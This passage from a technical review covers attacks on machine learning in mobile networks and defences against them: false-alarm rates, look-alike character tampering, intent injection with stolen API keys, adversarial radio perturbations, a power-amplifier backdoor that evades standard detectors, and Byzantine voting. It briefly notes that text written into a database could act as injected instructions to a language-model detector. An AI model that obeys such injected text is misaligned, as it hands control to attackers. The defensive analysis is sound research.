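Here *p* is the share of reports that are false, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate. In the table, *p* is fixed at one in 100,000 and *r* at 99%, and only *f* varies.

| False-alarm rate | False alarms per day | True alarms per day | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, about the rate implied for MARRS | 432,000 | 428 | 0.1% |
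| 0.1% | 43,200 | 428 | 1% |
| 0.01%, the KPM detector's best result | 4,320 | 428 | 9% |

MARRS had 95.8% precision because about 18% of its test windows were malicious. At the same false-alarm rate, its precision in this example would be about 0.1%. The KPM detector would have even more records to process because it checks each phone separately. The 500 phones in its largest test would send 43.2 million records a day, and 500 cells would have many times that number of phones.

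Some false alarms would still be useful because they would reveal ordinary faults. *Machine Learning-Driven Anomaly Detection for 5G O-RAN Performance Metrics* (2025) uses similar methods on KPMs to find such faults.

The detector flags signs that a phone's throughput is about to drop and neighbouring cells whose coverage is too poor for a safe handover. An unusual report may therefore result from a broken antenna, a new building or a crowd leaving a concert. An engineer would want to know about a broken antenna, but an alarm alone does not show that anyone falsified a report.

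### Grouping alarms over time

An operator can reduce false alarms by waiting for several suspicious reports from the same cell. Suppose it divides each cell's reports into groups of three and raises an alarm only if the detector flags at least two. If the detector's mistakes are independent, the chance of two or more false flags in a group is about 3 × 0.001², or three in a million. The 43.2 million daily reports form 14.4 million groups, so the operator would get about 43 false alarms a day instead of 43,200.

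The effect on true alarms depends on how the attacker spreads the false reports:

- If the 432 false reports fill 144 complete groups, the detector catches practically all of them. About 77% of alarms are then correct.
- If each false report is in a different group, an alarm also requires a mistaken flag on one of the two genuine reports beside it. The operator would catch fewer than one of the 432 a day.

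An adaptive attacker would choose the second pattern whenever a single report is enough. One report can be enough in the sleep loop, where a low reading can have an effect long after it is reported.

Mistakes are also rarely independent, because a crowd or a fault can make a cell's reports look strange for several minutes. In the worst case, all 43,200 false flags would fall into complete groups of three, and the operator would get 14,400 false alarms. With 144 true alarms, only 1% of all alarms would be correct, the same share as before grouping.

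*Rogue Cell* tested grouping in a version called S-MARRS, which flags a sequence of windows if most of them, or all of them, exceed the threshold. Precision rose from 95.8% to 100% in every configuration. The paper describes a trade-off with recall, which had been perfect without grouping. The malicious cell in this test did not space out its false reports to avoid the rule.

Grouping also takes time. A three-second wait for an alarm is acceptable for a model that decides every 15 minutes whether a cell can sleep, but a traffic-steering xApp may have moved the phones to other cells by then.

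### Look-alike characters

Some detectors read text instead of numbers. Phones and the network exchange named signalling messages to set up connections, and unusual sequences of messages can reveal an attack. *Robust Anomaly Detection in O-RAN* (Dayaratne, Pham and colleagues, 2025) studies a malicious xApp that alters the message names in the shared database. It replaces a few letters with characters from other alphabets that look the same on screen but have different character codes.

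The researchers used 1,016 messages, including 20 from attacks meant to deny a phone service. They trained ten autoencoders, each with a different window length, on normal messages. On unaltered data, most had F1 scores above 0.75. They then put look-alike characters in five messages, two from attacks and three normal. All ten autoencoders crashed at the first altered message in the test data because their software could not convert unfamiliar characters into numbers. After the crash, the detector could not catch later attacks, even those with ordinary text.

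Dayaratne and colleagues also tried Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose language model from Meta, without extra training. It processed every message without crashing, taking 0.07 seconds or less on average, but its F1 score was only 0.087 to 0.319. Flagging every message as an attack would have scored about 0.04. They suggest that better instructions could improve the model, but with these scores it could not replace a working autoencoder.

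A format check would be a simpler solution. Standard signalling messages have a fixed list of names, so software can compare each name with the list before passing it to the detector. Dayaratne and colleagues warn that handling the error might make the detector skip the message. A name that differs from a standard one by a single foreign character is strong evidence of tampering, so the software could raise an alarm on this basis alone. An adaptive attacker would then have to replace one valid name with another, which the check cannot detect and the experiment did not test.

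Using a language model also creates a weakness. The detector puts the messages in the same prompt as its instructions, so an attacker who can write to the database might add text that the model treats as an instruction.

### False instructions from an operator's account

The problem is more direct in networks that operators control through intents. An intent is an operator's request for a result, such as a minimum data rate in a district, which software translates into detailed settings. In an intent injection attack, someone hides malicious requests among legitimate ones.

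*Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) describes a study of this threat by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs. The attacker uses a stolen API key, a secret code that lets a program send requests, to submit intents that look like routine updates. Authentication does not block them because the key is valid.

Such an attacker could manipulate the sleep loop through the data rate the operator wants to guarantee, which the model of Reiss and colleagues takes into account. An intent that lowers this rate from 10 Mbps to 1 Mbps would let the model switch off more cells. The request has the right format and a permitted value, and no measurement can contradict it because it sets a target rather than describing the network.

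The researchers built a set of 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. They wrote 20 malicious ones and made nine variants of each, then deliberately changed some labels to represent ambiguous cases. A filter with 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious intents, although 96% of the intents it flagged were labelled malicious. Such a filter can miss a variant that makes the same harmful request in different words.

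The researchers then looked at the order and timing of intents. Their detectors examined up to six consecutive intents and flagged sequences that probably contained a malicious one for human review. The researchers tested four patterns, in which malicious intents arrived at a steady average rate, at random, increasingly often, or less and less often.

- A detector trained on labelled examples caught between three-quarters and 96% of the malicious runs, depending on the pattern.
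- A detector trained only on normal activity caught more than any other method in three of the patterns, but missed about a third of the runs in the steady one.
- An earlier detector that judged each request separately caught roughly half to 60% of malicious cases.

The four patterns were fixed in advance, so the test did not include an attacker who adapts to the detector. An attacker who knew the detector relied on timing could copy the rhythm of the operator's normal requests, and the steady pattern already caused trouble for one detector. Malicious intents were also far more common in the data than they would be in most networks, so false alarms could again outnumber true ones.

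Checking the effect of an intent may be more reliable than guessing the sender's motives. *NetInspector* (2026) checks proposed network policies against safety rules and the current state of the network, such as the capacity of each link. It is meant to catch honest mistakes by staff and explicitly excludes deliberately harmful intents, but a request that would overload a link is unsafe whoever sent it. Its checks can miss a series of requests that are harmful only in combination, such as several reservations that add up to more than a link can carry. *NetInspector* proposes keeping a running total of approved reservations to catch these.

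The translation also needs checking. In *SoK*, a review of systems that turn requests into network decisions, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that an answer can follow the required format and still exceed a shared quota or rely on contradictory observations. For the sleep loop, an operator could set a minimum guaranteed rate that no intent can lower without a second person's approval. An attacker with one stolen key could then still waste electricity by raising the guarantee, but could not use the intent to remove users' protection.

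## Protecting models that read the radio signal

The checks described so far apply to reports, which have a sender, a format and values that software can compare with other evidence. Some models instead take the radio signal as input, or measurements a receiver has just computed from it. A nearby transmitter can add its own signal to the intended one, and the antenna picks up only the sum.

Encryption protects the bits a signal carries but not the shape of the wave. In *Magmaw*, Chang, Sun and colleagues (2023) used a software-defined radio to attack links in which neural networks encode and decode images, video, speech and text. The attack lowered picture quality by up to 5.88 dB even on an encrypted image link, because it could damage the signal without reading it.

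An attacker can also corrupt the data before there is a message to protect. A phone may measure the radio channel while an attacker is transmitting, then send the wrong result to the base station over a secure connection. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Pilot Injection Against AI-Based CSI Feedback in FDD Massive MIMO Systems* that every bit arrives correctly, but the measurement is already contaminated. In radio sensing, a network that uses reflections to detect a drone cannot share a key with the drone. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2026) therefore conclude in *Secure Communications, Sensing, and Computing Towards Next-Generation Networks* that end-to-end encryption cannot be applied directly to radio sensing.

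### What reaches the receiver

At one frequency and one moment, the received signal is:

*r* = *h*ₛ*x* + *h*ₐ*d* + *n*

- *x* is the wanted signal.
- *h*ₛ is the channel from the wanted transmitter to the receiver, meaning how much the path weakens the signal and shifts its phase.
- *d* is the signal the attacker adds.
- *h*ₐ is the channel from the attacker to the receiver.
- *n* is random noise, much of it from the receiver's own electronics.

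The receiver measures *h*ₛ by having the transmitter send a pilot, a signal *x* that the receiver already knows, and dividing *r* by *x*. Suppose the pilot is 1, the true channel is 0.8 and there is no noise. An attacker with a channel of 0.5 transmits 0.4, which adds 0.2 to *r*. The receiver gets 1.0 and calculates a channel of 1.0 instead of 0.8. A legitimate signal over a channel of 1.0 would have produced the same *r*, so the receiver cannot detect the attack from this measurement alone.

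But the attacker has to get the phase right. At 3.5 GHz, lengthening the attacker's path by half a wavelength (4.3 cm) changes *h*ₐ from 0.5 to −0.5, so the same transmission lowers the estimate to 0.6 instead of raising it to 1.0. An attack on a neural network may depend on hundreds of such additions, all of which have to be in the right direction.

The other constraint is power, which researchers usually state as the perturbation-to-signal ratio (PSR), the power of the attacker's addition divided by that of the wanted signal. In the example the ratio is (0.2/0.8)², or about −12 dB. At −20 dB the addition has a hundredth of the signal's power, and at 0 dB the two are equal. Chang and colleagues kept the ratio between −20 and −10 dB so that the victim would mistake the addition for natural noise. A much stronger attacker is a jammer, which needs no knowledge of the model but is easier for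 the operator to notice.

Power ratios from different papers are not always comparable. Chang and colleagues measure power at the receiver. Zhai and colleagues measure it at the transmitters, so a poor path to the victim weakens the attack further than their ratio indicates.

### Why simulated attacks can fail over the air

Many experiments add the perturbation directly to the model's input, which assumes that *h*ₐ is 1 and that the attacker's timing is perfect. A real attacker usually knows neither the wanted signal's channel nor exactly when the two signals will meet.

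*Exploring Practical Vulnerabilities of Machine Learning-based Wireless Systems* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2023) tests RAFA, an attack that uses one antenna against a model that predicts the channel from base station to phone using the channel in the opposite direction. RAFA uses a single perturbation designed to tolerate timing errors and work on many inputs. The attacker estimates its channel to the base station, *h*ₐ, by listening to the base station, since a path is the same in both directions at the same frequency. Many networks use separate frequencies for the two directions, which would probably make this estimate less accurate.

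Across 16 phone positions, RAFA lowered the quality of the predicted channel by an average of 4.06 dB, from about 17.8 dB, and the achievable data rate by 27%. Its average power was less than 5% of the phone's. A perturbation designed without accounting for wireless effects did less than half as much damage, and no more than random noise. When the researchers removed RAFA's information about its own channel, its effect fell by 59.5%.

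Simulations can also make a model look safer than it is. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) adds perturbations digitally to get an upper bound on the damage, because the receiver's gain control and synchronisation make the worst over-the-air attack too hard to calculate. But this gives an upper bound only if the digital attack is the strongest possible.

In *On the Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Receivers with Unrolled LDPC Decoders*, Saini, Mohammadi and Gerstacker (2026) tested two neural receivers for 5G, which turn the received wave into estimates of the transmitted bits. The receivers seemed robust because standard attacks did no better than random noise, but these attacks were far from the strongest. They follow the model's gradient, which had to pass backwards through ten rounds of error correction and had almost vanished by the fifth.

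An attack that measured the damage before error correction avoided this problem. At −10 dB it made one receiver lose about half its data blocks, even on channels it had not been designed for. Random noise needed about seven times as much power to do the same. Saini and colleagues left out *h*ₐ and describe the result as a weakness of the receiver model rather than an attack that could be carried out over the air.

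### Classifying signals

Early research focused on modulation classifiers, which identify how a signal encodes its bits. *Adversarial Machine Learning Attack on Modulation Classification* (2019) attacked nine of them, and *Channel-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Wireless Signal Classifiers* (2020) accounted for the wireless channel. These attacks are now mainly of historical interest for mobile networks, where the base station tells each phone which modulation is used.

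A more current use is device fingerprinting, in which a classifier identifies a transmitter by tiny flaws in its components. This gives low-cost sensors a form of authentication without cryptography. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Deep Learning-Based Radio Frequency Fingerprint Identification*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) recorded signals from ten commercial LoRa devices, which are low-power radios. A single perturbation, prepared with almost no knowledge of the classifier, made it misidentify 81.7% of packets, compared with about 90% for random guessing among ten devices.

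With full knowledge of the model, the researchers could make 98.9% of packets appear to come from a device of their choice. This is the more serious result for a system meant to authenticate devices, because an impostor could pass as a legitimate device. However, they added the perturbations to the recordings digitally, so the success rate over the air could be much lower.

### Channel feedback

Zhai and colleagues studied the kind of two-sided compression that 3GPP is standardising in Release 20, which uses a neural network at each end. The phone estimates the channel from pilots, compresses the estimate to 208 bits and sends it. Unlike the phones in Le and colleagues' experiments, it does not falsify its channel report.

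The simulated attacker transmitted during the pilots with 40% of the pilots' energy. This raised the error in the reconstructed channel from 8% of the channel's energy to 121%, which is worse than the 100% error from assuming every channel value is zero. Random noise with the same energy raised the error only to 9%. The attack also cut the achievable data rate by 26%, because the base station aimed its signal badly.

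These figures assume a strong attacker with 32 antennas, a line of sight, and a channel to the phone that was, on average, as good as the base station's. The attacker also knew both neural networks and the pilots, and synchronised its transmissions with the base station's. Without a line of sight, an attacker who knew only the channel's statistics caused an error of about 14%, while one who knew the exact channel caused an error of 134%. Hiding the exact channel therefore helps most where buildings block the attacker's line of sight.

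The error also has to be measured at the base station, after reconstruction, because a test of the phone's estimate alone can rank attacks in the wrong order. One version of the attack maximised the error in the phone's estimate, and another maximised the error after reconstruction. The first did more harm at the phone, but its final error at the base station was 66%, compared with 115% for the second.

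### Choosing a beam

At high frequencies, a base station concentrates its signal into a narrow beam. Trying 128 beams to find the best one takes about 10 ms. *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026) uses a model that needs only 13 wider beams. The phone measures how strongly it receives each one, which takes about 1 ms in total, and the model uses the 13 readings to choose the best narrow beam.

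In a simulation of downtown Boston, the model chose the best beam 90.3% of the time. An attack that altered the 13 readings, rather than the radio wave, reduced this to 79.5% when the total change was a tenth of the size of the readings (−20 dB), 45.5% at −10 dB, and 4.7% in the extreme case where the change was as large as the readings (0 dB).

Someone transmitting from a nearby roof could not choose the 13 changes freely, because each would depend on *h*ₐ and on the timing of that beam. A phone could alter its readings directly, but that would be a falsified report and would mostly harm its own connection.

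### Estimating a position

Liu and colleagues also attacked a Wi-Fi positioning model that combines signals from 16 antennas on four access points. They used recorded channels for this test because they did not have the robot that had collected the true positions. RAFA added 0.71 m to the median error of 1.04 m, and it added more than a metre in 30% of cases. Random noise added less than 0.1 m.

The attack needed about half as much power as the user's own signal, compared with less than 5% in the channel-prediction test. A single antenna had to produce useful errors at four places, where its signal arrived at different times and strengths. Even so, a good connection does not prove that the position is correct. *Sec5GLoc* (2025) cites an earlier study, based on real 5G and Wi-Fi data, in which an attacker caused large positioning errors with little effect on communication.

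The table compares how realistic the tests were.

| Study and model | What the attacker altered | Attacker's channel included | Live transmissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues: image, video, speech and text links | Signal in the air | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues: channel prediction | Signal in the air | Yes | Yes |
| Liu and colleagues: positioning | Recorded channels | Yes | No |
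| Zhai and colleagues: channel feedback | Simulated pilots | Yes | No |
| Saini and colleagues: neural receivers | Simulated signal at the antenna | No | No |
| Ma and colleagues: device fingerprinting | Recorded signals | No | No |
| Khan and colleagues: beam selection | Simulated signal-strength readings | No | No |

### A backdoor made by a power amplifier

An attacker can also use the radio signal to plant a backdoor. *Physical Backdoor Attack Against Deep Learning-based Modulation Classification* (Salmi and Bogucka, March 2026), a simulation study, uses distortion from the transmitter's power amplifier as the trigger. An amplifier cannot reproduce amplitudes above a certain limit, so it clips them. The attacker slightly raises amplitudes within 10% of the limit, which causes extra clipping, and relabels these samples as one chosen modulation. A classifier trained on them learns to associate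 the distortion with that label. To activate the backdoor, the attacker later transmits an imitation of the distortion on top of a legitimate signal.

The training set had 10,000 symbols (the short blocks in which the transmitter sends data) covering 11 types of modulation. With 5% of the symbols poisoned, the attack succeeded about 95% of the time when the signal was 8 dB stronger than the noise. Two earlier backdoors, which altered the data after reception, needed 12% and 15% of the data poisoned to match that rate. The classifier's accuracy on clean signals stayed within about two percentage points of normal.

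Three standard backdoor detectors missed the backdoor. One of them, STRIP, randomly disturbs an input and measures how much the model's predictions vary. They should vary less when a trigger is present, but the scores were nearly identical, at 1.83 for clean signals and 1.81 for triggered ones. The trigger is hard to find because it resembles the distortion that amplifiers normally produce.

Salmi and Bogucka argue that attackers no longer have to break into the stored data, but their attack still depends on changing labels. An attacker who controlled only a transmitter could not change the labels if the operator took them from its own record of what each device was told to send. Salmi and Bogucka also added the trigger to the test signals without passing it through the attacker's channel, citing earlier work that found fading had no effect on triggers. This assumption needs a test with real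 radios, because RAFA lost more than half its effect when it did not account for its channel.

### Training on perturbed signals

Zhai and colleagues applied adversarial training to their compression networks, which learned to minimise:

*λ* × (error without an attack) + (1 − *λ*) × (largest error the attacker can cause)

The weight *λ*, usually 0.5, sets how much normal performance matters. Training alternated between improving the attack and improving the networks, so the defence never trained against a fixed attack. A new attacker then optimised its signal against the finished networks.

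The defence still gave some protection after the attacker adapted. In the case described earlier, it reduced the error from 121% to 59%. The error would have been 44% if the attacker had kept using the old signal, so a test without adaptation would have overstated the protection. Even 59% is about seven times the error without an attack, and the defence recovered only 18% of the lost data rate.

Repeatedly updating the attack during training reduced the error far more than simpler training did. In a separate comparison, an adaptive attacker caused an error of 176% with no defence, 171% after training on random noise, 130% after training against one fixed attack and 60% after the alternating method. The alternating method also raised the error without an attack from 6% to 9%. The training used the same type of channel and strength of attack as the test. An operator wouldn't know these in advance,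 so would probably get less protection.

In a first test of adversarial training against RAFA, Liu and colleagues recovered about half of the lost channel quality, but training time rose from about 5 minutes to 125. They do not say whether they recomputed the attack for the retrained model.

Khan and colleagues put the defence in front of the beam selector instead. An autoencoder learns to turn perturbed readings back into clean ones, and the selector then trains on its output. Accuracy under the 0 dB attack rose from 4.7% to 85.4%, compared with 45.3% for distillation, which had given mixed results on interference classifiers. The autoencoder adds 0.65 ms to the 2.83 ms prediction time. But the attacker computed the perturbation for the selector alone, so the 85.4% is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against an adaptive attacker, who would attack the selector and autoencoder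 together.

Chang and colleagues found that a defender could recognise and counter the RAFA attack because its perturbations were too alike. They adapted by training their own attack to vary its perturbations, and report that it still caused significant damage against strong defences.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing gives a classifier a mathematical guarantee. The receiver makes many copies of the input, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and takes the most common answer. If a share *p* of all possible noisy copies would give that answer, and *p* is more than half, no perturbation smaller than *R* can change it:

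*R* = *σ* × Φ⁻¹(*p*)

Here *σ* is the standard deviation of the noise added to each number in the input, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. *R* limits the size of the perturbation, measured as the square root of the sum of its squared values. The receiver can only estimate *p* from a sample, so the guarantee holds with a chosen level of confidence, such as 99.9%.

The guarantee covers every perturbation below the limit, including one from an attacker who knows the defence. It does not ensure that the model's original answer was correct. The limit applies to the numbers entering the model, so the operator has to account for any earlier processing that amplifies the perturbation.

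The guarantee requires a large amount of noise. An input of *N* numbers receives noise with a total energy of about *Nσ*², while the guarantee covers attacks with an energy of up to *R*², so the noise needs *N*/[Φ⁻¹(*p*)]² times the energy of the attack. For 128 I/Q samples, or 256 numbers, and a *p* of 99%, this is about 47 times. To withstand an attack at −20 dB, the receiver would have to add noise with almost half the power of the wanted signal, and the classifier would still have to give the same answer for 99% of the noisy copies.

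Running the model many times also takes time. Khan's beam selector takes 2.83 ms per prediction, so processing a thousand copies would take nearly three seconds unless the base station processed them in parallel. That delay might be acceptable for identifying a sensor once a day, but not for following a moving phone.

Chang and colleagues include randomised smoothing among the defences they consider. In this form, its guarantee covers only classifiers under small perturbations, so damage from their attack would not contradict it. Most of their targets reconstruct images, video, speech or text rather than choose between classes, and a channel estimate has no classes to vote on either.

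### More antennas, secret pilots and conventional algorithms

A receiver with several antennas gets a separate sum at each one. An attacker with one antenna transmits a single *d*, and the attacker's location fixes the proportions in which it reaches the receiver's antennas. A receiver that can estimate those proportions can cancel much of the attack, as it would ordinary interference. Doing so uses some of its capacity to separate users. Receivers at different sites make the attack harder still, but they need synchronised clocks and fast links to share what they receive.

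RAFA needed high power against four access points, which suggests that comparing what several receivers pick up could work as a defence, though the two RAFA tests involved different models. None of these experiments tested this defence. An adaptive attacker could also use several antennas, like the 32 in the simulation by Zhai and colleagues. Where the receivers have different owners, as in shared spectrum sensing, some owners may lie about what their receivers picked up.

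Pilots are an attractive target because standards fix their positions. In tests by Saini and colleagues, the most effective perturbation was concentrated on the parts of the signal that carried pilots, even though the attacker had no information about their layout. The base station and phone could use a secret key to change the position and pattern of the pilots. The receiver would then apply a pattern the attacker could not predict, which might scramble a prepared perturbation into something closer to random noise.

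Zhai and colleagues did not test secret pilots, but their attack indicates that small changes, such as switching among known pilot patterns, would not be enough. The attacker prepared one signal for a whole set of these patterns and did not adjust its shape to the one in use. Secret pilots would also require changes to the standards. They could not protect a phone's first contact with a cell, when the two do not yet share a key, and a jammer could still overpower them.

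Falling back to a conventional algorithm helps only if the attack exploits the neural network. In the channel-feedback experiment, the phone's estimator was already conventional, and its error rose from 0.5% to 191% before any neural network was involved. Replacing the compression networks would not have removed that error.

For beam selection, the base station could fall back to measuring all 128 beams and choosing the strongest. An attacker would then have to change which beam the phone actually receives best, instead of exploiting a weakness in the model. The full search takes about 10 ms instead of 1 ms, and an attacker who learned what triggers the fallback could force the base station to keep using the slower search.

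## Combining reports from many devices when some lie

A network that receives reports about the same thing from several devices can compare them, but it needs a rule for combining them into one decision. Researchers have studied such rules for years in cooperative spectrum sensing, where radios without a licence for a channel may use it while the licence holder is silent. A building can block the licence holder's signal from one radio, so several listen from different places. Each compares the energy it receives with a threshold and reports "busy" or "idle" to a fusion centre, which decides for all of them.

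Sending false reports to the fusion centre is called spectrum-sensing data falsification, or a Byzantine attack. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2015), in *Byzantine Attack and Defense in Cognitive Radio Networks*, distinguish two motives. A vandal reports "idle" when the channel is busy, so that the other radios interfere with the licence holder. A selfish user reports "busy" when the channel is idle, so that the others leave the channel to it. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) adds radios that send wrong reports because of a fault. The fusion centre may not be able to tell a faulty radio from a dishonest one, so its rule for combining reports has to handle both.

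### OR, AND and majority rules

The common rules all declare the channel busy if at least *K* of *N* radios report "busy". Under the OR rule *K* is 1, under the AND rule it is *N*, and under the majority rule it is the smallest number above half. If each radio independently reports "busy" with probability *p*, the fusion centre declares the channel busy with probability:

*Q* = Σ C(*N*, *i*) *p*ⁱ (1 − *p*)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, summed from *i* = *K* to *N*

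Here C(*N*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* radios from *N*. Suppose an honest radio detects a busy channel 90% of the time and raises a false alarm on an idle one 10% of the time. The table gives the results for five radios, with the detection rate first and the false-alarm rate second.

| Rule | All five honest | One always reports "busy" | One always reports "idle" |
|---|---|---|---|
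| OR | 99.999% / 41% | 100% / 100% | 99.99% / 34% |
| AND | 59% / 0.001% | 66% / 0.01% | 0% / 0% |
| Majority | 99.1% / 0.9% | 99.6% / 5.2% | 94.8% / 0.4% |

Under the OR rule, one selfish radio can keep all the others off the channel permanently. Under the AND rule, one malicious radio can make the others transmit over the licence holder every time. The majority rule loses only a few percentage points when one radio lies, but three liars out of five control the result.

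The sleep rule with the −110 dBm limit works like AND. The cell sleeps only if every phone's report allows it, so one dishonest phone can keep it awake. A majority vote would prevent this, but it would also switch the cell off when one honest phone in a basement has no other coverage. Voting works best when the right answer is the same for every device, as it is when devices report whether a channel is busy.

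### Why half the radios is the limit

Let *Pd* be the probability that an honest radio reports a busy channel as busy, and *Pf* the probability that it reports an idle one as busy. Suppose a fraction *a* of the radios senses equally well but always reports the opposite. The probability that a randomly chosen radio reports "busy" is then:

- (1 − *a*)*Pd* + *a*(1 − *Pd*) = *a* + (1 − 2*a*)*Pd* when the channel is busy
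- (1 − *a*)*Pf* + *a*(1 − *Pf*) = *a* + (1 − 2*a*)*Pf* when it is idle

The fusion centre can learn something only from the gap between these two probabilities, which is (1 − 2*a*)(*Pd* − *Pf*).

With *Pd* = 0.9 and *Pf* = 0.1, the gap between them is 0.8 if every radio is honest. If a fifth of the radios lie, the two probabilities become 0.74 and 0.26, and the gap falls to 0.48. Adding radios can make up for this. If each radio has a 20% chance of being a liar, a majority vote needs about 21 of them to match the 99.1% detection rate of five honest ones.

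If half the radios lie, both probabilities are 0.5 and the gap is zero, so the reports carry no information about the channel, however many there are. Kailkhura, Han and colleagues proved in *Distributed Bayesian Detection with Byzantine Data* (2013) that one half is the smallest share of liars that can make the reports useless, and that the fusion centre can then do no better than guess from how often the channel is usually busy. *A Survey on Security and Privacy Protocols for Cognitive Wireless Sensor Networks* (2013) traces the idea of such a threshold to work by Anand and colleagues in 2010.

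Lying radios that always report "busy" destroy less information, leaving a gap of (1 − *a*)(*Pd* − *Pf*). Even if 60% of the radios did this, a fusion centre programmed with their number and behaviour could still extract information from the reports, but a fixed majority rule would always declare the channel busy.

Zhang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Byzantine Attacks in RIS-Enhanced Cooperative Spectrum Sensing*, simulated attacks on networks of 8 to 12 radios, with relays that passed on their reports and a reflecting surface that improved reception. When fewer than half the radios lied, reporting the opposite every time was the most damaging strategy. When more than half lie, this strategy can backfire, because a fusion centre that knows that 80% of the radios always lie, for example, can reverse every report. Liars in the majority therefore do more harm by lying only part of the time,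 which held the error rate at 50% in the simulations. Extra radios, extra antennas and a larger reflecting surface improved the results when there was no attack, but did not help against part-time lying. The attackers did not need to know the fusion rule or the state of the radio channels.

### Collusion and trusted sensors

The one-half limit depends on several assumptions. Kailkhura and colleagues assume that all radios sense equally well, that their errors are independent, and that each liar acts alone on its own measurement. They also assume an honest fusion centre that receives every report without transmission errors and knows what share of the radios lie, but not which ones.

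Colluding liars break two of these assumptions. They can share their measurements before reporting, which gives them a better idea of the true state and lets them all lie at once. As Zhang and colleagues explain in the 2015 survey, the share of liars needed to make the reports useless is then:

*a* = *g*ₕ / (*g*ₕ + *g*ₗ)

Here *g*ₕ is *Pd* − *Pf* for the honest radios, and *g*ₗ is the same difference for the liars before they falsify anything. If both are 0.8, the limit is 50%. If the liars know the true state perfectly, *g*ₗ is 1 and the limit drops to 44%. If the honest radios also have poor reception, with *Pd* = 0.7 and *Pf* = 0.3, it drops to 29%.

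Even when the number of liars is below the limit, they can do more damage by colluding than by acting independently. With two independent liars among five radios, a majority vote detects a busy channel 77.5% of the time. If the two liars know the true state and always vote against it, the vote is correct only when all three honest radios are right, which happens 72.9% of the time.

A sensor that the operator owns and protects limits the damage. If its error rate is 10%, the fusion centre can rely on it alone and be right 90% of the time, even if all the other radios lie. The fusion centre can also judge the other radios by comparing their reports with the sensor's. This comparison works only where the sensor and the radios should receive the same signal, so a sensor on a roof is little help in judging a radio in a cellar. According to the 2015 survey, colluding liars can imitate the statistics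 of honest radios well enough to avoid detection even when the fusion centre has trusted sensors.

### Reputation weights

A fusion centre that makes a decision every few seconds can learn which radios to believe. In a simple scheme, it counts how often each radio disagrees with the final decision. If the decisions are right, an honest radio with a 10% error rate disagrees about 10 times in 100, while one that always lies disagrees about 90 times. The fusion centre could exclude every radio with more than 30 disagreements, or give a radio's reports less weight as its disagreements accumulate. An early version by Chen and colleagues (2008) collected weighted reports one at a time until the evidence for "busy" or "idle" was strong enough.

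The scheme judges the radios against a decision they helped to make, so once liars control the decision, honest radios lose their reputations and the liars gain more influence. Checking the reports against outside evidence can prevent this. For example, if the fusion centre declares a channel idle and the radios' transmissions then collide with the licence holder's, the "idle" reports were wrong. But a false "busy" report leads to no transmission and therefore no collision, so this check catches vandals but not selfish users.

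An attacker can build a good reputation before it starts lying. Suppose a radio reports honestly 1,000 times and then lies 50 times in a row. It will have disagreed with about 145 of 1,050 decisions, or 14%, which is well below the limit of 30%. Its disagreement rate over the last 50 decisions is 90%. Judging radios on recent behaviour would expose this attacker, but it would also exclude an honest radio that spends a few minutes behind a building.

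Some attackers adapt to the reputation system. The 2015 survey describes liars who estimate how suspicious they look, report truthfully when the risk is too high, and resume lying once their reputation has recovered. Others lie only when their votes can change the outcome. A radio that lies in a tenth of its reports would disagree with about 18% of decisions, so it would stay under the 30% limit and could lie only at the busiest moments. An operator can limit the harm by making reputation quicker to lose than to gain and by capping each radio's weight, however good its record.

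The licence holder can also discourage lying by charging all the radios for each collision. A selfish user can then lose more by lying than it gains. However, honest radios pay the same charge, and the charge may not deter an attacker who only wants to cause damage.

### One person with many identities

Majority rules count reports, but one person can send many of them. If a fusion centre has ten honest radios, an attacker who registers ten false ones reaches the one-half limit alone. Researchers call this a Sybil attack, and *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) lists it as a threat both during training and when a model is in use.

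Reputation can make matters worse. The attacker can build trust in all ten identities at the same time, and replace any that the fusion centre excludes. If new identities start with full weight, the attacker loses no influence by replacing them. If they start with almost no weight, honest new devices also have little influence, which is a problem in a cell where phones constantly arrive and leave.

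The best defence is to make each identity expensive. In a mobile network, an identity requires a SIM and a subscription, so an attacker has to pay for every extra vote. The operator can also count at most one vote per customer account and, when operators share a network, treat all of one company's cells as a single voter. Physical evidence also helps, since ten supposedly separate phones may be one transmitter if they always appear in the same place and their signals arrive over the same radio path.

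These defences need information that O-RAN applications often lack, because KPMs usually do not identify the phones that supplied the readings. An xApp that receives only an average cannot distinguish 50 customers from one customer with 50 SIMs. The operator therefore has to limit each account's influence before the base station combines the readings, or send the xApp a count of distinct accounts with each average.

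### When devices send model updates

In federated learning, devices train a shared model without handing over their data. A server sends the current model to each device, or client, which trains it on local records and sends back an update. The update lists how much each of the model's parameters (internal numbers) should change. The server averages the updates, applies the result to the model and starts another round.

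*Security and Privacy in O-RAN for 6G* (2026) describes federated learning for O-RAN in which base station components train on their own KPMs, the near-real-time RIC combines their updates, and the non-real-time RIC combines those results across a wider area. The raw telemetry stays on the components, so the RICs cannot inspect it for falsified records. An attacker can poison a client's training data and let the client train normally, or can forge the update directly. *PCDM* (2026) studies data poisoning by an attacker who captures or impersonates wireless clients but cannot otherwise alter their local training.

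With a plain average, any client can move the result anywhere by sending a large enough number. Robust aggregation rules limit this influence. Suppose four honest clients propose changing two parameters by (1.0, 2.0), (1.2, 1.8), (0.9, 2.1) and (1.1, 2.1), and an attacker proposes (10, −10).

| Rule | Result |
|---|---|
| Average of the four honest updates | (1.05, 2.00) |
| Average of all five | (2.84, −0.40) |
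| Coordinate-wise median | (1.10, 2.00) |
| Trimmed mean | (1.10, 1.97) |
| Krum | (1.00, 2.00) |

The coordinate-wise median sorts the five values for each parameter and takes the middle one. The trimmed mean drops the highest and lowest value for each parameter and averages the other three.

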